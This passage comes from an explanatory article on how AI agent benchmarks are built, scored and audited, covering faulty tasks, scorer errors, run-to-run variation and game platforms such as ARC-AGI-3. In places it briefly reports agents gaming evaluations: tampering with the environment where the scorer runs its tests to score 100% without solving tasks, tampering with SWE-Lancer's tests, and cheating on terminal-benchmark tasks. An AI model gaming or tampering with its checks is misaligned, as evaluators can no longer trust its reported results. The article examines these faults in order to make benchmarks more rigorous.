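The post's checklist also includes measuring how efficiently an agent discovers how an environment works. This seems to conflict with the principle of fitting the interface to the agent. If evaluators turn a hospital's unusual appointment system into tools the agent already knows, they remove something a general agent would have to learn on the job. UniACE removes much of this learning by giving every model a structured description of each tool.

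The two aims are compatible if designers separate the channel an agent uses from the system behind it. Each agent should get the format it works with, whether text or images, but all of them can still face unfamiliar commands, error messages and booking rules. An agent that makes three failed requests before its first successful appointment has learned the system more efficiently than one that makes 30, but a pass rate alone would score them equally if both complete every task.

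In any new test environment, an agent can seem to learn quickly because it already knows similar tools, for example if its developers trained the model on them in their own harness. Designers could reduce this advantage by generating new command names and formats for each test. They would also have to change some of the rules, because changing only the names would mostly test whether an agent reads the documentation.

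## Does a pass mean the task was done, and would the result recur?

Tau-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer passes these tasks if the booking database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, which gives an agent that does nothing a slightly higher score than one built on GPT-4o.

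### Faulty tasks and faulty scorers

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a result. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the scorer records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

The Tau-Bench requests lack task validity because an agent can reach the right outcome, leaving the ticket alone, without knowing any ticket rules. A task can also lack validity because even a skilled agent cannot complete it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, that asks for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data.

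They also describe a failure of outcome validity in WebArena. An agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the scorer recorded a failure. Scorers can also accept bad work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test data but not the data's shape or memory layout, so code that would break on other inputs could pass.

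The two faults aren't always easy to tell apart. If the Tau-Bench scorer had also checked whether the agent explained the refusal to the customer, it would have caught the idle agent.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 well-known benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and turned what they learned into a checklist with three parts:

- **Task validity.** Designers should state tool versions, start every task from a clean state, keep the reference answer out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release. They should also run a reference solution to show that the task is possible.
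- **Outcome validity.** The checks depend on how the benchmark scores results. Text matching should accept equivalent wording but give no credit for listing every possible answer. A comparison of final states should accept every valid end state and notice unwanted changes elsewhere. If a language model acts as judge, designers need evidence that it is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people.
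- **Reporting.** Designers should publish data and code, estimate the effect of known flaws, and report statistical uncertainty and baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, Tau-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The table shows how much some of the faults could change a score.

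| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-Bench (airline) | Doing nothing passes some tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can tamper with the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Scorer credits attacks that did not work | About 33 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
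| OSWorld (Chrome) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The Tau-Bench and SWE-Lancer figures measure how much an agent could gain without doing the work. They are not evidence that any published score was inflated by that much, since a good agent that correctly refuses every impossible request rightly earns the same 38 points as the idle one. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying because they come from re-examining the work of real agents.

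Some later benchmark makers have applied the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a separate agent scores results on data the tested agent never sees. Another agent, which the makers compared with human judges, looks for cheating. The makers also list what the benchmark lacks, mainly a baseline from human researchers.

### Error rates in the audits of 2026

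The audits published in 2026 report very different error rates, largely because they examined different things. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports the highest rate, with serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that engineers reviewed. But OpenAI had chosen those problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

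OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, working five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

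The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Loose tests explain some of those passes. Others may occur because the models saw the expected solutions in training.

Dong and colleagues checked the verdicts on 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Two language models reviewed every failure, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4–22.0%). In 10.7% of cases the agent had actually succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The error rate was 21.7% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena, though each had only about two dozen cases.

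At those rates, an agent with a recorded score of 40% would have completed about 46% of the tasks (40 + 0.107 × 60), if all its recorded passes were correct. Dong and colleagues did not examine passes, so they could not test that assumption.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong passes by running purpose-built attempts, whose correctness is already known, through the official scorers. A scorer should pass a reference solution and the same solution with a harmless extra step. It should fail an empty attempt and a near miss that skips a step or gets one value slightly wrong. Of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to Tau-Bench, the scorer judged every attempt correctly in 89. In 33 tasks it accepted at least one near miss, and on average it caught only 53% of them. In 23 of the rest, it gave an empty attempt full marks.

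So official scorers make both kinds of error, and auditors mostly find the kind they look for. Deliberate cheating is another risk. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three leading coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the agent could tamper with the environment where the scorer ran its tests.

The widest audit used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those for agents and tool use. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, 73% held up fully and 91% at least partly, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently.

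Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that rise may be spurious, because removing hard tasks that were wrongly flagged as faulty would also raise scores.

### How to write a task that is hard for the right reason

Most of these faults start with the person who writes the task. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) offers a guideline for writing tasks, which he describes as personal opinions. It is based on his experience contributing to and reviewing Terminal-Bench since August 2025, not on an experiment comparing tasks written in different ways.

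He argues that people write benchmark tasks as they write prompts, with hints and repetition to help the agent succeed. He wants tasks to state the goal briefly instead, but completely enough that any agent that meets it will pass the tests. Tests should check the outcome and leave the method open. One task required setting file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some of its tests tried the operations, which is a fair check. Others inspected the permission settings directly and might have rejected a different arrangement that worked equally well.

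Bercovich also distinguishes conceptual difficulty from clerical difficulty. If an agent analyses a set of invoices correctly but fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number, the task measures attention to formatting. Making a task longer, or giving the agent too little memory without telling it, adds equally uninteresting difficulty. He recommends reading the logs of failed attempts to see whether a task is hard or merely unfair and, before releasing the task, running a version that invites the agent to cheat. He cites an audit of five terminal benchmarks in which agents could cheat on more than 15% of tasks.

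The advice to keep instructions short is risky because they may leave out something the tests require, as OpenAI found in many SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Short instructions work only if the tests require nothing beyond the stated goal. Bercovich admits he probably feels more strongly about this than most Terminal-Bench reviewers.

### Would the same agent pass again?

An agent may get different results on repeated runs of the same task, even if the task is sound and the scorer is perfect. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of a long episode. Setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero doesn't remove the variation, because servers can round and order their calculations differently from run to run.

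In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a 3-point gap could easily be luck. Averaging five runs of each agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.9.

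Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty from having few tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each task in half of a category and a 30% chance in the other half, and a benchmark samples 100 tasks from that category. After one run of each task, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate across the category is about ±10 points. Five runs of each narrow it to about ±7, and more repeats can't narrow it below about ±6. Evaluators should therefore use repeats to measure how reliable an agent is on given tasks, and add tasks to measure how well it does in general.

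Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from success. They defined twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources
- **Robustness:** whether performance survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions
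- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results

Outcome consistency here is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and part of Tau-Bench. Overall reliability rose only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on Tau-Bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with injected tool failures, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The formula may partly explain this, since it gives an agent that always fails a task a perfect consistency score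 on that task.

Faulty tasks distort measurements of reliability too. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of Tau-Bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining 26, accuracy rose and most agents' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. The study covers only two benchmarks with one harness each, and models released since mid-2026 may be more reliable.

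Newer work suggests that variation between runs is still a problem. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores when failed runs were included. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, averaging five runs would raise that share to about 76%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, reports the most variation on tasks that span several applications, where runs can diverge at more points. On one task, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but only one could reproduce it.

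### Success on any attempt or on every attempt

Researchers often summarise repeated runs with two numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, its pass@4 (at least one success) is about 99% and its pass^4 (success every time) is about 24%. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on which metric is reported.

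The gap depends on how successes are spread across tasks. If an agent always passes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, both numbers are 70% for any k. Comparing real results with the formulas shows how much luck is involved. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, reports three runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code.

| Tasks | Average | Any of 3: observed / if independent | All 3: observed / if independent |
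|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.6% | 56.3% / 78% | 21.9% / 6% |
| Hard | 13.7% | 32.4% / 36% | 2.9% / 0.3% |

The "if independent" figures apply the formulas to the average. On easy tasks, the observed results are far from those figures, so the agent solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. The observed results on hard tasks are close to the figures, so which tasks the agent solved in a given run depended largely on chance. There were only 32 easy and 34 hard tasks, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

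Pass@k is the relevant number when someone can easily recognise a good attempt, as a programmer with a thorough set of tests can. A railway company whose agent cancels tickets gets only one attempt with each passenger, so it should care about pass^k. Pass@k also magnifies scorer errors. If a scorer wrongly passes 5% of bad attempts at random, an agent that cannot do a task has a 19% chance of passing at least once in four tries.

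### Environments that change or break

A perfectly consistent agent can still score differently a month later because the environment has changed. One task in Terminal-Bench (2025) involved downloading a YouTube video, and YouTube's anti-bot defences changed so often that a solution could work one day and fail the next. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine of the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1 relied on outside resources that had changed since release, and eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach.

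Computing resources alone can change scores by more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore sets generous limits, including eight hours per task, which leading models rarely reach.

Some runs produce no result. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to anything from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on the missing 23. That range is wide enough to change the order of two models with close scores.

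Freezing the environment prevents most of this drift. It is less suitable for agents meant to use the live web, and Dong and colleagues suggest putting dates on those tasks and their answers instead. When repairs are unavoidable, version numbers can show which results remain comparable. Terminal-Bench changes the first number when evaluators must run agents again, the second when they only need to rescore old runs, and the third when old results remain valid. Version 4.1, listed by Artificial Analysis, keeps the 66 tasks of 4.0 and updates only the scorers.

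### Work that only people can judge

Automatic scoring makes it practical to repeat runs, but it favours tasks with an end state a program can check. A program can confirm that a seat is reserved, but it can't reliably assess whether a legal argument is persuasive or a proposed experiment is worth doing.

Human judgement is expensive and imperfect. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro took about 1,430 individual assessments (286 tasks, five engineers each), and the engineers sometimes disagreed. Using a language model as judge is cheaper, but the two models that reviewed failures for Dong and colleagues disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 cases. Bercovich reports that Terminal-Bench 3 allowed a model judge only in rare cases where it essentially never erred, for example if several different models always reached the same verdict. Even then, agreement is limited evidence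 that the verdict is right, because the models may make the same mistakes.

Another option is to have AI write a scoring program for each task. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues built a harness for this, and its scorers agreed better with the official verdicts than those from seven other harnesses running the same model. But on Terminal-Bench, the scorers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so they are too strict to replace human-written tests there.

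A practical compromise is to score everything automatically and have people check a random sample of both passes and failures. If the scorer passes a share f of bad attempts and rejects a share m of good ones, then

true success rate = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

If a scorer passes 10% of failed runs (f) and fails 5% of successful ones (m), a recorded pass rate of 44% corresponds to a true rate of 40%. This correction is only as accurate as the sample used to estimate f and m. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents know when to stop a flawed data analysis. Experts confirmed 39 of its 40 labels for cases where the agent should stop, but 16 of 20 for cases where it should continue. With only 20 cases, the true agreement rate for the second group could be from about 58% to 92%. Error rates can also differ between agents, especially if developers have trained one against a similar scorer,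 so evaluators need a separate sample for each agent they compare.

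## How well do game and simulated-world platforms meet the criteria?

Games avoid many of the scoring faults that affect office and programming tasks, because a game's rules determine the score and a program can apply those rules exactly. Games do less well on sampling, held-out environments and adaptive difficulty. The platforms of the 2010s solved some of these problems, but a single platform rarely solved several of them.

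### Platforms of the 2010s

The Arcade Learning Environment gives agents the screen image and joystick controls of Atari games. All the games come from one console, the list is short and public, and researchers usually train and test agents on the same games. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned that so few games lead to overspecialisation. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) noted in *Avalon* that agents may even succeed by memorising sequences of moves. Researchers were still using Atari in 2026 to compare training methods, and a fixed list helps with this because new results are comparable with old ones.

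The video game description language (VGDL) is a notation for the rules of two-dimensional arcade games. Designers can use it to write a new game for each test and keep it hidden, but all the games are of one broad kind. Researchers built a platform called GVGAI around VGDL, and Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 version for language models.

OpenAI instead collected existing environments. Gym put control problems, simulated robots, board games and Atari games behind one programming interface. Universe could include almost any program that people use, with the agent seeing the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It launched with a wide variety of environments, 1,000 in all, but had no rule for selecting or weighting them and no common scale for their rewards. OpenAI later dropped Universe. Gym's interface survives in Gymnasium, a successor that the Farama Foundation now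 maintains.

Microsoft's Project Malmo and DeepMind Lab let researchers configure 3D worlds. Malmo uses Minecraft for tasks that range from navigation to collaboration, and DeepMind Lab offers first-person mazes and games of laser tag. Both let a designer vary one feature at a time or hold some worlds back for testing, but neither requires it. Malmo's low speed was a practical obstacle. Albrecht and colleagues found that it ran at under 50 steps per second on one graphics processor, so simulating 50 million steps would take more than 11 days. They also found MineRL, a later Minecraft platform built on Malmo, equally slow.

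### Twenty tasks in one world

Avalon, released in 2022, is a survival game set on generated islands. The agent has an energy level that rises when it eats and falls when it is injured. The reward at each step is the change in energy.

All 20 tasks use this reward and the same physics and controls, and differ only in the world. For a climbing task, the generator puts food where the agent can reach it only by climbing, and for a bridge task, it puts a chasm between the agent and the food. Sixteen tasks each require one basic skill, and four combine several.

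This design largely solves the problem of finding a common scale. Albrecht and colleagues recorded about 215 hours of play by 32 people on the 1,000 test worlds, with at least five players per world. They set random play at 0 and average human play at 1. The simulator also produces identical results from the same starting seed and actions, so other researchers can check a run by repeating it exactly.

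The tasks were very hard for agents. The best-performing algorithm trained for 500 million steps and averaged 0.27 on the basic tasks and 0.04 on the combined ones. During training, the program made worlds slightly harder after each success and slightly easier after each failure. Without this adjustment, agents scored close to zero on all tasks. The adjustment applies only to training, and every agent is tested on the same 1,000 worlds.

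Agents trained on only the 16 basic tasks did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents trained on all 20. This could mean that they learned to combine skills, but the evidence is weak because the scores were so close to zero.

The reward also doesn't show how an agent got its food. Some agents opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping instead of lifting it, so success at the door task doesn't prove that an agent understands doors. Because the rules never change, even a perfect score would show mastery of only one game. A language model would need an adapter to play, since the agent receives small images and controls a head, a body and two hands with continuous movements. The company that made Avalon, Generally Intelligent, has since renamed itself Imbue and turned to language-model agents.

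### How AI GameStore adapts popular games

AI GameStore starts with games that people already enjoy. Ying and colleagues could not simply use the 100 popular games they had selected, because of copyright and because the originals run on different systems, often too fast for AI models. They rebuilt each game in four stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a JavaScript version from a description of the game. The new version must use only the keyboard, have several levels, allow pausing and keep a score that rises with progress.
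2. A language model writes scripts that play the draft automatically, then fixes any bugs they expose.
3. A person plays the game and describes what is wrong or missing, and the model revises the code. This took an average of 4.7 rounds per game.
4. Three annotators rate how much the game demands of seven abilities, such as planning, memory and social reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 5.

A game takes about 30 minutes to produce. To check the copies, 25 people played adapted games and compared them with video clips. They rated the mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity to the original game and 17 for similarity to an unrelated one.

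People can also invent variants of the games. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In one variant, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but has a limited view, so the player must reason about what the cat can see. Variants like this would make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but Ying and colleagues have not yet used them in an evaluation.

### Seven models and 106 people

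Each of the 106 people played ten games, with two minutes per game and no practice. The seven models played every game three times. The models are too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game every second while they generated the key presses for the next second. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

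For each game, Ying and colleagues calculated the model's score as a percentage of the median human score and limited the result to between 1 and 10,000. They then took the geometric mean over all 100 games. GPT-5.2 scored 8.3, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.5. Qwen-3-VL-32B scored lowest, at 4.7. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

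These numbers are easy to misread because a geometric mean is very sensitive to failures. An agent that matched the median human on half the games and scored zero on the rest would get √(100 × 1) = 10. If the lower limit were 0.1 instead of 1, the same agent would get about 3.

Ying and colleagues report that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games, but their breakdown is a little more favourable. Models scored under 1% on 30–40% of the games and typically 10–30% on the others, with a few results above the human median. This pattern fits the overall scores, since the geometric mean is about 7 if 35% of the games are at the lower limit and the rest are at 20. The scale doesn't subtract the score of random play, so some of the models' points may be luck.

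Models did about as badly on games where timing hardly matters, so slow reactions are not the main explanation for their poor results. Ying and colleagues conclude that the biggest weaknesses were memory, planning and working out hidden rules. The evidence for this is thin, because planning is the main demand in only four games, working out hidden rules in three and memory in none, compared with 39 for timing and movement.

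Ninety of AI GameStore's 100 games are private, which protects their exact layouts and levels. But the models have probably read about the original games, and the prompt describes each game. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how well models play familiar kinds of games, and only to a small extent how well they learn unfamiliar ones. Other researchers can rerun the ten public games freely but have to ask for access to the rest.

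In a later test on the public games, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the original harness. Both the model and the harness had changed, so it is unclear which one helped. The difference may also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the lower score runs from about 2 to 17. The seven original models all date from 2025, and progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been rapid since then, so current models may no longer score below 10.

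### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent gets no description of the game and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. It sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and may have up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. The designers leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Nothing happens until the agent acts, so slow models are not at a disadvantage. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

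The ARC Prize Foundation hired game designers and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Ten members of the public tried each game. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they played it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The foundation also ran programs that act at random to make sure that luck alone would almost never win a level after the first.

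The final collection has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Fifty-five of the private games are for testing commercial models, so their content reaches the developers' servers. The other 55 are for a competition in which agents run offline. The private games share few rules with the public ones, which makes the collection a much stronger test of how agents handle unfamiliar games than Avalon or AI GameStore.

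### Scoring by efficiency

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. It leaves out those who failed, so it represents a fairly capable player. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

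A single score that combines success and efficiency can hide large differences between agents. Here, an agent that completes three of five levels with twice as many actions as a human scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%. An agent that completes all five levels with about 3.2 times as many actions as a human gets the same score.

To save money, the official test stops an agent that takes more than five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible because such a level would earn less than 4% anyway. But if stopping also prevents the agent from reaching later levels, the effect could be large. Suppose an agent takes six times the human number of actions on the first level while it works out the rules, and then matches the human baseline on the other four. It would score 0 with the limit and more than 93% without it.

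### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows the scores of some leading models on the private games. The standard set-up keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward. The adapted set-up, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, also keeps the model's reasoning and shortens long histories.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four frontier models | 0.5% | – |
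| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for November come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without specifying the set-up. This is presumably the adapted set-up, since the score is so far above 79%.

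Part of the rise in scores comes from changes in the test. In July, OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's standard set-up discarded its model's reasoning, and ARC Prize replied that using the same set-up for every model made comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores from both the standard set-up and an adapted one. The choice affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up but appears to lose in the adapted one.

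The set-up cannot explain most of the rise, however, because the best standard score also rose from 0.5% to 79%. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss a game's rules or, once they understand them, to play about as efficiently as people. This suggests that most of the gain came from understanding more games. The scoring formula may still make progress look more sudden than it was, since an agent that halves its actions can quadruple its score.

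GPT-6 Astra in the adapted set-up used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than people. The model saved actions by writing compact notes about each game's objects, rules and planned moves. It cost far more than human players, however. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

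### Did agents learn to learn, or learn the format?

A high score is better evidence of general ability if nobody prepared the agent for the benchmark. The foundation tries to limit its official leaderboard to agents that weren't prepared for it, but it cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. If a developer had trained a model on generated imitations of the games, as the foundation suspects happened with its earlier tests, the model would have already encountered the format of the private games, even though the games themselves were new to it.

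The offline competition shows that purpose-built systems can do well. The winner of a 2025 preview, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC Prize announced that the first milestone prize of the 2026 competition went to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs went on to win the competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

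Another entry used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on one graphics card and reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours. The agent, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), tests ideas about the rules with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. By comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 5.8% in ARC Prize's own tests in October. The models and games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preparation for the format can raise scores a great deal.

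The competition scores are still some evidence of general skill. Frieder's agent did not train on the test games, and keeping a record of confirmed rules would be useful in almost any unfamiliar software. The best way to find out how general the skill is would be to run the same systems, unchanged, on new games in a different format. If their scores held up, most of the skill would be general.

Results from specialised harnesses need the same caution. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running it in an agent system called AVO. Such a result supports a claim about unfamiliar games only if the games were hidden and nobody had designed the system around similar ones.

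Researchers also disagree about what the early failures meant. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The foundation says perception was not the limiting factor, citing Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect score on a variant of one game with a better harness. But that harness let the model run Python code on earlier screens, which may have helped it identify objects in the grid. If perception was the obstacle, scores below 1% were poor evidence about the models' ability to learn rules.

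### What the fast rise says about the design

The hidden games prevented agents from reaching 100% by replaying known solutions. The main weakness was that credit is capped at 1.15 times human efficiency, so an agent that uses half as many actions as a human scores no higher than one that uses 87% as many. The adapted scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost identical, and would be even if the newer model were twice as efficient. Publishing uncapped action ratios would reveal some of the differences in efficiency that the cap hides.

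ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for the best models in the adapted set-up, but it can still separate weaker ones, such as Grok 4.7 (10.1%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.8%).

The rise also doesn't show how well the skill carries over to messier settings. ARC Prize says its games have predictable rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but said the key question is how robust that ability is. A perfect score is strong evidence that an agent can learn small, consistent worlds by experiment, but weaker evidence that it could learn a hospital's appointment system, where other people change the records and the goals may conflict.

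### Do tournaments remove the ceiling?

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google and the data-science site Kaggle launched in 2025, has AI models play one another at games such as chess, so the difficulty depends on how well the opponents play. Each game's rules determine the winner, and ratings put the results on a single scale.

But a tournament challenges the best model only while it has serious rivals. If one model wins every game, the results set a minimum for its rating but no maximum, much like a score of 100% on a fixed test. In chess, organisers can add a conventional chess program that plays far better than any person, but no such program exists for a newly invented game.

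Telling closely matched models apart also takes many games. If there are no draws, a model that wins 55% of the time is rated about 35 points higher than its opponent, and it takes around 400 games to distinguish this from an even match with reasonable confidence. Comparing ratings over time requires keeping old opponents unchanged.

Familiarity is the larger problem for claims about general agents. People have written about chess for centuries, and language models have read much of that writing, so a rising chess rating is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar rules. Tournaments therefore provide much of the difficulty that fixed games lack, but not the novelty. Organisers could get both by having agents compete at games created for each tournament, perhaps written in VGDL or made by AI GameStore's method.

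### Comparison of the platforms

In the table, "depends" means the platform leaves the choice to whoever builds a benchmark on it. AI GameStore and ARC-AGI-3 get "partly" for adaptive difficulty because better agents reach harder levels, but neither has anything beyond its last level. Both also get "partly" for interface because the results depend on a particular harness. ARC-AGI-3 gets "partly" for repeatability because its games replay exactly, but outsiders cannot run the private ones.

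| Criterion | Arcade Learning Environment | Gym and Universe | Malmo, DeepMind Lab and VGDL | Avalon | AI GameStore | ARC-AGI-3 | Game Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Partly | No | Depends | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Held-out environments | No | No | Depends | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Diversity | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Common scale | Partly | No | Depends | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
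| Adaptive difficulty | No | No | Depends | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Neutral interface | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Valid scoring | Yes | Depends | Depends | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatability | Partly | Depends | Depends | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

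## How well do suites of computer and office work meet the criteria?

Suites of computer and office tasks are harder to score than game platforms. A game's rules determine who has won, but a video or a legal memo has no built-in test of quality. The suites' tasks are, however, closer to what people want agents to do.

### AgentBench and GAIA

AgentBench and GAIA both date from 2023. AgentBench covers a range of environments, while GAIA covers a range of questions that require web browsing, other tools and several steps of reasoning. GAIA can test almost any kind of agent because its scorer checks only the answer, but a correct answer doesn't show how the agent found it.

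By 2026 AgentBench and GAIA had become mainly points of reference. Researchers still use GAIA, for example in the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues described earlier. General AgentBench, a 2026 suite, takes no tasks from AgentBench despite the similar name. Neither AgentBench nor GAIA is among the 14 benchmarks in the comparison table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026. That is only one company's selection, but there is good reason to move on from both suites, because developers have had three years to train on them and a high score is now weak evidence of how an agent will perform in unfamiliar environments.

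### Gaia2 and a world that doesn't wait

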